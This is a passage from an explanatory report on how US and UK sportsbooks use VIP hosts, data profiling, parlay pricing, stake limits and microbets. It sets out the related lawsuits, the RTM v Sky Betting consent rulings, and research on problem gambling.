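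Early's case fills some of that gap. DraftKings sent Early nearly 300 responsible-gaming messages, but Early does not remember any of them interrupting the betting and recalls "getting pummeled with promos at the same time". On the way to diamond status, Early also crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify potential problem gamblers, yet the company kept giving rewards. However, Early is one person looking back after recovery, and reporters tend to find customers for whom things went badly. ProPublica is now asking bettors to upload their histories from both apps. This could show how often warnings and promotions reach the same people, though the volunteers will probably include too many heavy losers.

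### The FanDuel customer in Senator Blumenthal's letter

On August 10, 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Paul Tonko and Valerie Foushee demanded that FanDuel end its VIP programme. Their letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) focuses on Terry Thompson, a customer who wagered $18.5 million with FanDuel and lost over $1.5 million. FanDuel gave him champagne, Super Bowl tickets and, in late 2024, a personal video from the baseball star Bryce Harper. The lawmakers write that Thompson took out several mortgages and sold shares in a business to keep betting.

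They present all this as fact but cite only the Philadelphia Inquirer's article, which takes much of Thompson's story from a lawsuit Thompson filed in March. The letter therefore adds political weight to the allegations but no independent evidence. The video is better documented, because the newspaper obtained a copy. There is no evidence that Harper knew of the addiction, and Harper has denied knowing how FanDuel would use the recording.

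Thompson could stake $18.5 million on FanDuel without ever having that much because winnings went back into new bets. Popular Information's *New lawsuit alleges DraftKings and FanDuel are digital heroin* puts the loss at about $1.52 million and reports that almost all the bets were microbets on NFL games. FanDuel thus kept about 8.2% of the money staked, compared with 4.5% on the standard even-chance bet. Thompson also lost about $336,000 on DraftKings.

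The Inquirer describes text messages that show how a host can contact a customer after losses. In late December 2022, after Thompson had lost more money, the host asked whether Thompson was going to take "a little break" until the new year. Thompson answered, "I'll try." On January 13, the host offered two tickets to the Super Bowl, where Thompson's favorite team was about to play. Thompson's lawyers allege that FanDuel wanted Thompson to see the host as a friend. A few texts can't show what the host intended, but the first suggests that someone at the company had noticed the losses, and the ticket offer came within weeks.

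FanDuel replied to Congress on August 14 without mentioning Thompson. It wrote that hosts are salaried and that their pay doesn't depend on how much customers wager or on the results. This removes one obvious incentive. But FanDuel also said the programme aims partly to keep VIPs from leaving for competitors, and it didn't say whether it judges hosts by how many they keep. Hosts are trained to recognise signs of problem gambling, and they discuss limits and timeouts with customers. Company policy permanently excludes anyone who tells FanDuel they have a gambling problem, which can protect people who admit a problem but not the many who hide one.

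FanDuel left five of the lawmakers' eight questions unanswered, according to Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Answers Some Of The Questions Posed By Congress*. One was whether it ever targets VIP perks at bettors who are on a losing streak or cutting back. Another was how many VIPs had tried to cut back or close their accounts and received perks instead. Legal Sports Report's *Congress Demands ‘Real Answers’ From FanDuel, Reiterates VIP Questions* (2026) reports that the lawmakers called the reply a "complete failure to respond" and sent the same questions again in September, with a deadline of September 17.

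### What the addiction lawsuits allege

Kavita Fischer, a Pennsylvania psychiatrist, sued DraftKings in federal court in New York in February 2025 for negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She had lost more than $400,000 in a year on casino games across several apps, according to Sayre's *They Were VIP Gamblers With Betting Problems. Now, They're Suing DraftKings*. The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* had already reported that gambling companies tracked the swings in her betting and gave her bonus credits that kept her playing.

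Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program ‘Preyed On’ Gambling Addicts* sets out unusually specific claims from the complaint against DraftKings. DraftKings made Fischer a VIP on December 8, 2022. Between January 1 and April 2, 2023, Fischer made 446 deposits, almost five a day, totalling more than $208,000, and lost over $153,000. In January Fischer emailed the host about possibly deciding to "quit gambling completely", also asked for some VIP rewards, and received $500 in casino credits the same day. On March 21 Fischer asked DraftKings for a loan to pay the mortgage. The host replied by asking whether Fischer was still playing within budget, but Fischer received six promotional emails over the following week. According to How Gambling Works, the host also gave Fischer $250 in free play soon after the loan request.

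Fischer alleges that DraftKings sent incentives "despite and/or because of their knowledge" of the addiction. "Despite" and "because of" are very different accusations. If the emails are as described, they are strong evidence that DraftKings had reason to suspect a problem and kept sending offers, but they don't show that it chose Fischer because of the addiction. A system that rewarded every customer with large deposits would have sent much the same messages.

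Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel on April 3, 2025, accusing them of using machine learning to find and exploit vulnerable bettors, including people with signs of gambling disorder, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1427* (2026). The city alleges that the companies used tools including predictive models, personalized promotions, app notifications and VIP programmes to maximize each customer's lifetime value. A lifetime-value model favors heavy losers even if it wasn't designed to detect addiction, so Baltimore could be right about who received the offers and still struggle to prove that the companies were looking for vulnerable people.

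Other plaintiffs have less evidence. Farley and Fox (2026), in their *Class Action Complaint* against both companies, allege that the sportsbooks used betting history and deposits to decide when and how to send promotions. They allege this "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but don't know first-hand. Farley estimates deposits of about $11,000 over four years, far below the sums in the VIP cases. Thompson's suit, which names the NFL and the data company Genius Sports as well as the two sportsbooks, has 16 counts, including negligence and unfair trade practices. DraftKings and FanDuel declined to comment on it to Front Office Sports. Their public defense, given by Kalani and in FanDuel's letter, is that they monitor play, offer tools to every customer and step in when they see risk.

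The figures for Fischer and Thompson come from their complaints, not from court findings. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge generally assumes the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so a plaintiff who survives that stage has not yet proved them. Baltimore filed in the city's Circuit Court, and the case later reached the federal district court in Maryland.

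The judge in the DraftKings sign-up bonus case provisionally held that gambling losses can count as a legal injury. Fischer's negligence claim also depends on whether a sportsbook has a legal duty to protect a customer it has reason to think is addicted, and on how much of the $153,000 Fischer would have lost without the credits and the host.

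## Sky Betting and Gaming: can a person with a gambling problem consent to profiling?

One British customer's case has gone to trial, unlike the American lawsuits over VIP programmes. RTM, as the courts call him to protect his identity, was a problem gambler who bet with Sky Betting and Gaming, which Insurance Journal (2025) identifies as a unit of FanDuel's owner, Flutter. His claim covered 2017 to early 2019 and relied on data-protection law, which governs how organizations use information about people. The courts therefore had to decide whether he had consented to the company's cookies, profiling and marketing, and did not have to decide whether a bookmaker has a duty to protect an addicted customer.

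A company needs a legal ground for using someone's data, such as consent or, in some cases, its own "legitimate interests". But British regulations separately require consent for most marketing emails and for cookies, the small files that a website stores on a visitor's device and reads later. If RTM's consent was invalid, the emails were unlawful whatever the company's business reasons, and he could claim compensation for losses they caused. RTM won in the High Court in January 2025 and lost on appeal in April 2026, and a further appeal is pending.

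### The data and the marketing

RTM began by asking gambling companies for copies of the data they held on him. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court: Sky Betting ‘parasitic’ in targeting problem gambler*, the evidence showed that Sky Betting kept about 500 data points on each customer and updated them in real time. Two outside companies supplied more: 83 from Signal and 19,000 from Iovation. The Guardian reported that Sky Betting had gathered hundreds of thousands of pieces of data about RTM, probably counting individual records rather than types of information.

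The marketing team used the data points to divide customers into segments for its campaigns and to build propensity models, which predict what a customer is likely to do next. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes three of these models. One predicted whether someone who bet before matches would also bet during them, to find customers receptive to encouragement. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games. A third flagged "abnormally high activity customers" on a particular game so the company could improve their offers. A risk-detection model would also flag unusually heavy play, so the company could have treated the same result as a reason to send fewer offers.

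RTM received about two marketing emails a day on average, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), and the Guardian reports more than 1,300 over two years. The company had rated him a "high-value" customer. It also had rules for cutting off marketing to customers at risk, but he never triggered them. The High Court judge, quoted by Computer Weekly, found that someone of his modest means could not reach the financial triggers, even when he was spending all the money he could get and more. He reportedly lost over £45,000 in ten years, an average of about £375 a month. A trigger set high enough to avoid flagging wealthy customers would miss losses of that size, even if they were ruinous for him.

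Sky Betting's witnesses accepted at trial that some of the customers most attractive to its marketing team might also be among those most at risk of harm. Nobody counted how many, but this is sworn evidence from the company that the two groups can overlap. The DraftKings reporting only suggested such an overlap.

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that there was no evidence that the company had used cookies to personalize its direct marketing. The High Court had found that it had, and much of the press coverage repeated this. The company used cookie data for advertising on social media and other websites, which RTM had not complained about. It built the profiles behind his emails mainly from his transactions. Blocking cookies would therefore have done little to stop the profiling, because a betting company can learn most of what it needs from a customer's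 account.

### What RTM clicked

When RTM activated his account in April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a banner stating that by using the site he agreed to cookies. Sky Betting later accepted that this was an inadequate way to get consent. He began receiving direct marketing on July 28, two days after he opted in, according to the company's records. RTM did not remember opting in, and the company couldn't show exactly what he had done to opt in.

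In spring 2018, shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, Sky Betting asked its customers to consent again. According to its records, on April 6 RTM scrolled through new terms and ticked two boxes, scrolled through a privacy notice and ticked two more, and then kept his current preferences, which left the marketing on. He didn't remember any of this either. He testified that if he had ticked the boxes, it would have been to make the material go away.

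### The High Court's three-part test

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and requires the company to prove that the person consented. The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, identified three elements in these requirements.

The first was subjective: what the customer actually thought about, understood and wanted. The judge set a fairly low minimum for this, because businesses can't examine every customer's state of mind. The second was autonomy. If a customer had barely engaged with the question, she asked whether not engaging was a free choice, and she set a high standard for that. The third was evidence, meaning whether the company could prove what it relied on.

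Suppose two customers tick the same consent box without reading the notice. One is busy and decides the terms aren't worth the time. The other can think only about getting to the next bet. On Collins Rice's reasoning, the first has freely chosen to consent without knowing the details, and the law should respect that choice. The second may not have chosen freely, so the tick may not count as consent.

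She found that RTM was like the second customer. He had the legal capacity to make decisions, but he had clicked the cookie buttons without thinking and had little idea that the company was feeding data on his behavior into models to market to him. She accepted that he was "genuinely astounded" to learn this later. His gambling problem had impaired his autonomy "to a real degree", and his responses to the marketing were themselves part of the problem, so they could not make up for the missing consent. She held that his consent was, in particular, "insufficiently freely given", though she allowed that the case might be a close one.

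Collins Rice found that Sky Betting's 2018 process gave the company reasonably robust grounds for believing that a customer who ticked the boxes had probably made a real choice. But if a particular customer challenged the consent, the company had to prove that this customer had consented. Probabilities about customers in general were not enough, so a few consents would fail even with the best possible process.

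AWO, the law firm representing RTM, said afterwards that gambling companies might have illegally profiled thousands or even tens of thousands of vulnerable customers. The judge made no such finding and, as UK Human Rights Blog points out, confined her decision to the circumstances of the case and the period in question.

### The Court of Appeal's objective test

On April 21, 2026, the Court of Appeal held that this test was legally mistaken. Lord Justice Warby wrote the main judgment and the other two judges agreed. In his view, consent is something a person does, and a court judges it from the outside.

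The company must first prove that the customer signified agreement through a statement or other clear action, such as ticking a box. It must then prove that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. To decide, a court looks at what the two sides communicated to each other and at their general relationship. It does not consider what the customer was thinking, or whether the customer was too vulnerable to make a fully autonomous decision.

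Warby drew on earlier European cases. In *Planet49*, an online lottery used a pre-ticked box, and the court ruled that failing to untick it was not consent. In *Orange Romania*, a telephone company required an extra form from customers who refused to let it store copies of their identity documents, and this requirement interfered with their freedom to refuse. Both companies lost because of how they had asked for consent, and neither result depended on what any individual customer had understood.

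Warby also argued that nobody could comply with Collins Rice's test. A company can design a clear form, but it can't rule out an addiction it has no means of detecting. Sellers of alcohol would face the same problem, as would any business whose customer had secretly been blackmailed or forced at gunpoint into clicking. He also found the standard opaque. Collins Rice had placed RTM's consent below the required quality, but Warby couldn't identify the units in which quality was measured or the threshold.

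The judges disagreed about how RTM's craving affected his consent. Collins Rice had accepted that he wanted the marketing, and perhaps craved it, but she thought the craving made his consent defective. Warby saw it as evidence that he did wish to receive the emails, and reasoned that the law generally holds adults with capacity to their choices, including irrational ones.

The company won on its other grounds of appeal too. Neither side had argued for the three-part test at trial, so Sky Betting never had a fair chance to answer it. Collins Rice should also have found that RTM opted in on July 26, 2017, most likely by ticking a box, since there was no evidence of any other way he could have done it.

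An objective test can still take some account of who the customers are. Warby accepted that a business's risks and the kinds of people it deals with might require especially simple and clear language, for example. A company that never properly asked for consent would also fail the test. In September 2024 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, reprimanded Sky Betting for using advertising cookies to process people's data without consent between January and March 2023. Decision Marketing reports that a tracking pixel on the site led to about 40 third-party marketing cookies. The regulator found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

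After losing in the High Court, Sky Betting said it had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years. The cookie breach happened during that period, which is a reason not to take the statement as proof that the company had fixed its handling of data.

### Fairness toward vulnerable customers

Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner had both proposed a softer version of the objective test, under which a gambling problem could matter to consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. RTM's lawyers did not adopt this argument, and Warby rejected it. This version would have required a court to examine two states of mind instead of one, and a company might have had to prove that a customer was not impaired, or that it could not have known.

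But Warby suggested other ways the law might protect such a customer. If customers tell a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, their agreement might not be "unambiguous". Separately, the GDPR requires companies to process data fairly even when they have consent. It might be unfair to use someone's data when the company knew, or should have known, that something had overridden their will. A court could then consider whether the company had broken one of the Gambling Commission's codes for protecting vulnerable people. The Commission also has its own opt-in rules for marketing.

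These remarks do not bind later courts, because RTM had not argued the points. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) nevertheless warned organizations that the remarks may have made a different line of argument possible. In *Clarifying consent on cookies*, Leiu, Corner and Mant also advise that vulnerability may be relevant to fairness.

At trial, Sky Betting's lawyer had accepted that a gambling company can't rely on its legitimate interests to market to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler. Collins Rice made no finding that Sky Betting had such grounds in RTM's case.

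### What the courts still have to decide

The Court of Appeal set aside RTM's victory and ruled that the case must return to the High Court. It left open how much of the consent question the High Court would reconsider, including whether his July 2017 opt-in passes the objective test and whether the 2018 process produced valid consent.

RTM also has claims that do not depend on that argument. He alleges that Sky Betting used his data unfairly, collected more than it needed, kept it too long and used it for purposes beyond those it had stated. His existing unfairness complaints are about the company's privacy notices, which he says did not make its purposes clear. He would probably need the court's permission to add Warby's suggested argument about what the company should have known.

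Even if the company broke the law, RTM, like the plaintiff in *Vest*, would have to show that the marketing made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. No judge has examined whether it did, because the High Court had postponed all questions of compensation to a later hearing.

The UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission on September 28 to appeal on part of his case (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). The court's summary lists three issues: whether consent has a subjective element, when the Court of Appeal may decide a point without hearing one side on it, and when it may send a case back to a different judge. The summary does not specify which of these the permission covers. The objective test remains the law unless the Supreme Court rules otherwise.

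### Protection against certainty

Collins Rice's test in the High Court protects people in RTM's position better, but it leaves businesses less certain whether a customer's consent is valid. Suppose a bookmaker has a million customers who have opted in to marketing. If 8.9% of them gamble problematically, as Tran and colleagues estimate for sports bettors worldwide, that is 89,000 people. Under the High Court's test, an unknown number of their consents would be invalid. The company could not tell which ones from the boxes customers ticked, because all million ticked the same boxes. *“Consent” must be assessed objectively, says Court of Appeal* (2026), a lawyer's commentary published by Information Rights and Wrongs, describes businesses as having faced claims they might have had no reasonable way to defend.

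To reduce that risk, a company might have to investigate its customers' mental health, so a rule meant to protect privacy could lead to more surveillance. But Collins Rice observed that gambling companies market to their customers for commercial reasons, and don't need to do so to let them gamble. A company that couldn't accept the uncertainty could send fewer emails, and its customers could still bet. This is a good answer for gambling marketing, but the same definition of consent covers charities, newspapers and hospitals, where losing some uses of data might matter more.

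The objective test lets companies know whether they are complying, but a ticked box can then count as consent even from someone who is gambling compulsively. Someone who opts in during a good month stays opted in during a terrible one unless they withdraw, which they must do when they are least able to. Consent law gives the company no reason to notice that the customer's state has changed. The company can meet the standard with a better form while its models keep selecting the customers who respond most.

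Warby's fairness argument could fill part of this gap, because it would depend on what the company could see. It would also be a narrower remedy, since a court could hold that two offers a day became unfair once the warning signs were clear, without making every earlier use of the customer's data unlawful.

Yet the argument would bring back some of the uncertainty that Warby wanted to avoid. A court would still have to decide whether gambling had overborne the customer's will and whether the company should have realized it, and he considered similar questions too complex for a test of consent. The protection it offered would depend heavily on the words "should have known". If only actual knowledge counted, a company would be safer not looking for signs of addiction. If a court also asked what the company should have known, Sky Betting would have to explain why 500 data points were enough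 to identify RTM as a valuable customer but not as one in trouble, and a company that had shelved its risk-detection model would find it harder to claim it didn't know.

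## Setting odds, suggesting parlays and limiting winners

A customer's losses depend partly on the odds, the kinds of bet the app shows, how fast each bet finishes and how much the company lets the customer stake. Software determines much of this, and some of it varies by customer.

### From a probability to a price

A bookmaker estimates how likely an outcome is, then pays slightly less than that probability would justify. Whelan, in *Why Bookmakers Love Multi-Leg Bets*, gives the rule:

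odds = (1 − margin) / probability

These are decimal odds, the total payout per dollar staked if the bet wins. With an even chance and a 4.5% margin, the odds are 1.91, equivalent to the standard American price of −110, or $110 staked to win $100.

The probability comes from a statistical model, and it changes during the game. If the home team falls behind and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 30%, the same rule raises its odds to 3.18 and cuts the visitors' odds to 1.36.

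Bookmakers also change the odds as money comes in. *Optimal Bookmaking* (2019), a mathematical paper, assumes that a bookmaker can't choose how many people back each side but can speed up or slow down their bets by changing the odds. If money accumulates on the home team, the bookmaker can cut that team's odds and raise the visitors', which limits its loss if the home team wins.

But a bookmaker can sometimes make more money by leaving the two sides unbalanced. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) compares two bookmakers in a deliberately crude model. One centers its prices on bettors' average belief, and its expected profit is proportional to L², where L measures how widely their beliefs vary. The other knows the true probability and sets the most profitable prices it can. Its expected profit is proportional to L² + 3Δ², where Δ is the gap between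 the average belief and the truth. If that gap is a third of L, knowing the truth raises expected profit by a third. An accurate model is therefore worth most when bettors as a group are wrong, for example because they overrate a popular team.

### Which parts are personal

A sportsbook usually posts the same odds for all its customers, but it can choose each customer's odds boosts, suggested parlays, order of bets on the screen and maximum stake. A boost is in effect a personal price. If two customers both see odds of 1.91 and one has a boost to 2.10, a winning $100 bet returns $210 to that customer and $191 to the other. A stake limit matters just as much, because good odds are worth little to someone who can bet only $5.

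Some evidence suggests that bookmakers could post different odds for each person. In a trade interview with SBC News (2019), the supplier gbet said its software let an operator offer a "personalised price" to an individual customer. Another supplier, SBTech, told SBC News (2019) that it could split pricing models by groups of players. More recently, the sports data company Sportradar has advertised "personalized pricing" on its *Alpha Odds* page, with prices that respond to factors including customer behavior.

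However, "personalized" can mean tailored to the bookmaker. Sportradar's *Alpha Odds expands into Cricket* (2025) describes the product as pricing tailored to each betting operator, based on what that operator stands to lose. The company says the product raised clients' profits by 11% in 2024. All of these sources are suppliers describing their own software, and none shows a sportsbook posting different odds to two of its customers. Researchers could check for this by opening the same bets on several accounts at the same time and recording the odds before any boost.

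Massachusetts told its staff to survey how licensed sportsbooks use AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). New York has proposed barring companies from using AI to customize bonuses or wagers (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*).

### The arithmetic of a parlay

A bet at −110 on an even chance returns an average of 95.5% of the stake (0.5 × 1.909). A parlay of four such bets on separate games pays about 13.3 times the stake but wins only one time in 16, so its average return is 83% (0.955⁴). The average loss on a $10 stake is $1.70 for the parlay, compared with 45 cents for a single bet.

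The odds on each leg are no worse than usual. A parlay gives the same result as betting $10 on the first game, putting the whole payout on the second, and so on until a leg loses or all four win. A customer who did this would bet about $37 in total on average and lose 4.5% of it, or $1.70. Replacing four separate $10 bets with a $10 parlay therefore slightly reduces a customer's average loss, but replacing a single $10 bet with one makes the loss almost four times as large.

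New Jersey publishes separate figures for parlays, which Whelan (2026) sets out in *Compounding an Edge?*

| New Jersey | Staked, 2021 | Kept by sportsbooks, 2021 | Hold, 2021 | Staked, 2025 | Kept by sportsbooks, 2025 | Hold, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parlays | $2.48 billion | $434 million | 17.5% | $3.94 billion | $755 million | 19.2% |
| Other bets | $8.42 billion | $336 million | 4.0% | $8.30 billion | $407 million | 4.9% |
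| All bets | $10.90 billion | $770 million | 7.1% | $12.25 billion | $1,163 million | 9.5% |

Customers staked 12% more in 2025 than in 2021 but lost 51% more. Roughly half of the rise in the overall hold came from the shift toward parlays, and the rest came from higher holds on both parlays and other bets.

Parlays have also been getting longer. The average American parlay grew from 4.2 legs in January 2022 to 5.0 two years later, according to a Citizens Bank report that Whelan cites, though its data came from a bet-tracking app that attracts engaged bettors. Bookmakers encourage longer parlays with payout boosts that grow with each leg. One British bookmaker offered 2.5% extra on two legs and 55% extra on fifteen. At a 5% margin per leg, even with the boost, bettors lose an average of about 8% of their stake on two legs and 28% on fifteen.

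Many customers seem not to know how much they lose on parlays. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026) describes a study of 444 people who had bet at least $100 in the previous month and let researchers collect their account histories. Participants expected roughly to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Those who bet mostly on parlays predicted slight losses, and their predictions were the furthest from their actual results. The researchers recruited through online ads, so the sample may not represent bettors in general, but they compared predictions with account records, which is much better than relying on memory.

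If the odds on each game are wrong in the bettor's favor, a parlay compounds the bettor's edge instead of the bookmaker's. Whelan used a standard model of risk-averse choice to test when this makes a parlay worthwhile. With a 1% edge on even chances, five legs multiply the expected profit per dollar by about five but the variance by about 34. In the model, separate bets are better when each leg has less than about a one-in-three chance of winning, and a parlay should have at most two legs when the chance is between a third and a half. The typical five-leg parlay makes sense only if each leg has at least a 70% chance of winning, and few popular bets do.

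This rules out one explanation for the popularity of parlays but leaves the simplest one, that people enjoy a small chance of a large payout. A person can reasonably pay $1.70 for that, as with a lottery ticket, if they know the price.

### Same-game parlays and suggested bets

A same-game parlay combines outcomes from one game, such as a team winning and its quarterback throwing at least two touchdown passes. These outcomes are correlated because a team whose quarterback throws touchdowns is more likely to win.

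Say each of these has a 50% chance, but the team wins 70% of the games in which the quarterback throws two. Both then happen 35% of the time, not 25%. If the bookmaker multiplied the two prices, a winning bet would return 3.64 times the stake, and the customer would gain 28% on average. *Correlated parlay betting* (Davis, Dawson and Krieger, 2018) found this kind of link in college football from 2005 to 2015: when favorites beat the point spread, games were more likely to go over the predicted total score. Many sportsbooks protected themselves by refusing some or all same-game parlays.

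Simulation made it possible to sell same-game parlays. Software simulates the match thousands of times, with random variation, and counts how often all the legs win together. If both legs of a two-leg parlay win in 35,000 of 100,000 simulations, the bookmaker uses a probability of 35% and adds its margin. *Impossible vs Improbable* (Britvec, 2025), a white paper from the odds supplier Huddle, describes storing the simulation results in a database so that the software can price large numbers of combinations efficiently.

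This makes the margin much harder to see. When a parlay combines separate games, a customer can multiply the posted odds and check that the parlay pays the same. In the example, fair odds would be 2.86, and the ordinary margin on each of the two bets would lower them to 2.60. If the app offers 2.43, the margin is 15%, but the customer sees only that 2.43 is less than 3.64, the product of the posted odds, and can't tell how much of the difference is due to correlation.

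The individual legs can be expensive too. Whelan collected 174,891 quotes from 14 American sportsbooks for bets on a football player to score a touchdown. Even among the 10% of bets with the shortest odds, the average odds were 2.01 and the player scored only 45% of the time, a return of about 90 cents per dollar bet.

Apps can build such parlays for the customer and suggest them. Sportradar sells operators "individualized betting recommendations", tailored bonuses and automated player profiling, according to its page for *Insight Tech Services*. A recommender of this kind scores many possible bets for one customer and shows the highest-scoring ones, so its suggestions depend on what the score measures. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of accepting a suggested $20 single bet and a 6% chance of accepting a $10 parlay. If the company ranks bets by the chance of acceptance, the single bet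 comes first. At New Jersey's 2025 holds, the expected revenue is 0.10 × $20 × 4.9%, or 9.8 cents, from the single bet and 0.06 × $10 × 19.2%, or 11.5 cents, from the parlay. A company that ranks by expected revenue will therefore show the parlay first, even though the customer is less likely to accept it.

Sportradar doesn't specify on its page what its recommendations maximize. Front Office Sports reports that Terry Thompson and another bettor, Christopher Sage, allege in their lawsuit that FanDuel and DraftKings use behavioral data to create and market "personalized gambling opportunities" based on each customer's betting history. Bloomberg Government's *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the apps as defective products and object to features that promote microbets and parlays. They would need the companies' internal records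 to show how the recommenders rank bets.

### How sportsbooks find and limit winners

A bookmaker relying on wins and losses alone would need nearly 900 bets to distinguish a bettor with a 2% edge from an ordinary customer with reasonable confidence. Their average results differ by about 6.5 cents per dollar bet, while the result of a single $1 bet at −110 has a standard deviation of about 95 cents.

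Closing line value is much quicker. It compares the odds a customer got with the final odds before the game, which reflect more information and betting. Someone who takes 2.10 on Tuesday for a team that closes at 1.91 on Sunday beat the closing odds, whether or not the team wins. A customer who does so repeatedly will probably win in the long run.

The sportsbook can then lower the customer's stake factor, a number that scales the normal maximum bet. If the maximum is $1,000 and the stake factor is 5%, the customer can bet up to $50.

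The Massachusetts Gaming Commission began studying these limits in 2024. It obtained stake factors, closing line values and VIP status from the operators, and published the results in its *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025). Operators were more likely to have lowered limits for customers who consistently beat the closing line, and to have raised them for those who did not. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs, while very few limited customers were. Carrie Torrisi, who heads the commission's sports wagering division, answered yes when asked whether sportsbooks restrict winners and let losers bet more, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette.

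On average, operators had limited 0.64% of accounts as of December 10, 2024. Of the limited accounts, 70% could bet less than a quarter of the normal maximum, including 13% that could bet less than 1% of it. The overall figure may understate how common limits are among regular bettors, because the commission had asked operators for the number of registered customers, some of whom rarely or never bet. Six months later, most customers in the data had the same stake factor, even if their closing line value had changed substantially.

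The commission did not publish how strong the correlation was or how many customers had their limits raised. It asked operators whether they use AI to set stake factors or choose VIPs, and whether they check what a customer can afford before assigning a host. It promised to keep the answers confidential.

At an earlier meeting, operators said they limit very few people, and often because of how they bet rather than whether they win, according to Vixio's *Operators Explain Wagering Limits To Massachusetts Regulators*. BetMGM said it limits about 1% of its Massachusetts players. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Operators Discuss When They Limit Bettors* reports that the companies did not consider limits a major problem. The operators' explanation is compatible with the commission's data, since closing line value measures how someone bets, but that measure is useful to sportsbooks mainly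 because it predicts who will win.

Limits do have a benefit for other customers. If a sportsbook had to accept any stake from someone who hears about injuries before the odds change, it would protect itself by worsening the odds for everyone or by dropping minor markets. BetMGM's representative similarly said that the company wants to offer most customers competitive odds and a wide choice of bets.

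The objection is that the customers who can bet as much as they like are the ones who lose. Restricting winners doesn't by itself take money from anyone else, and it may get ordinary customers better odds. Raising limits is more worrying, because a higher maximum matters only to someone who wants to stake more than the normal limit, and the company gives it mostly to people whose betting suggests they will lose. Some of them can afford the losses, but the company can't tell which ones from closing line value.

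Sportsbooks can use stake factors to restrict one customer quickly without closing the account. They could use the same control to lower the maximum bet for someone who is chasing losses. Harm is harder to measure than closing line value, so they would make more mistakes, but a mistaken limit is easy to reverse.

*Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that a consultant told the commission the best solution was to let in exchanges, prediction markets and sportsbooks that welcome skilled bettors. An exchange earns fees whoever wins, so it has less reason to turn winners away. Letting in these operators would help skilled bettors but not the customers whose limits have been raised.

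In February 2026 the commission chose to require sportsbooks to tell customers within 48 hours that they have been limited and to give a specific reason (Edelstein, 2026, *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why*). The rule also covers people limited years earlier. The commission set a start date of June 1, subject to waiver requests. Its staff had also suggested studying proportionate limits, under which a sportsbook that cut someone to 1% of the normal maximum could not raise anyone above 199%. This would restrict how far sportsbooks can raise limits, which the notification rule does not address.

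### Live betting and microbets

Live betting, also called in-play betting, means betting after the match has started. Its fastest form is the microbet, a bet on something like a single pitch or point. Because these are over in seconds, the sportsbook needs models that produce new odds automatically throughout the match.

Faster betting increases losses even if the odds stay the same. A customer who stakes $20 once on the result of a baseball game loses 91 cents on average at a 4.5% hold. Sixty $20 bets on individual pitches cost about $55 at the same hold. Bettors also have little time to think between bets, and Open Forum's *Micro-betting snares more vulnerable Australians* argues that this makes it harder for them to reflect on how much they have been gambling.

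*Who Bets on Micro Events (Microbets) in Sports?* (Russell et al., 2019) surveyed 1,813 Australian sports bettors and scored them on the Problem Gambling Severity Index. Of those who placed microbets, 78% were in the problem gambling range and 5% had no gambling problem. Among the other bettors, the figures were 29% and 28%. The researchers concluded that microbets appeal almost exclusively to people with gambling problems, so a ban would be well targeted.

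The 78% figure probably doesn't apply to American apps. The sample contained unusually many heavy gamblers. Even among people who did not microbet, 29% were problem gamblers, more than three times Tran and colleagues' worldwide estimate for sports bettors. Australian law also stops licensed operators from taking live bets online, so customers had to phone, visit a venue or use an unlicensed site. People who did so were probably more committed gamblers than Americans who can bet live in an app.

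The survey also measured microbetting and gambling problems at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Microbets may cause problems, or people who already have problems may seek out faster bets. Impulsive people may be prone to both, and the microbettors in the survey scored higher on impulsivity.

*More frequent use of live sports-betting features is associated with increased risk* (Farrell, Bennett and Myles, 2026) compared 85 Australians who scored 5 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) with 84 who scored lower. All of them bet at least monthly, and the groups were matched on age and gender to rule those out as explanations. The higher-risk group used live betting more often. A randomly chosen member of that group would rank higher on live betting than a randomly chosen member of the other about 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 56% to 72%), where 50%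 would mean no difference. The higher-risk group also more often watched matches inside a betting app and used cash-out, which settles a bet before the event ends.

The higher-risk group bet on about twice as many days a month, which gave them more chances to try every feature. That can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the two groups used parlays equally often. Parlays cost more per dollar staked, but this study found no sign that people with gambling problems favor them, though it could have missed a small difference. It also can't show whether they favor microbets, because the survey grouped microbets with other bets on events within a match.

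The higher-risk and lower-risk groups were about equally likely to have received a matched-deposit offer, but the higher-risk group reported being more likely to deposit immediately to qualify. This fits the expectation of the model's critics that the customers DraftKings labeled "elastic" include many people with gambling problems, although it relies on people's own accounts of their behavior rather than measured responses to a promotion.

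*The Relationship Between In-Play Betting and Gambling Problems in an Australian Context* summarizes research on customers of bwin, a European betting site. Those who bet live often and intensively in their first month, with widely varying stakes, were more likely to report gambling problems when they later closed their accounts. Account records show that the betting pattern came before the report, although some of these customers may have had a problem before they joined.

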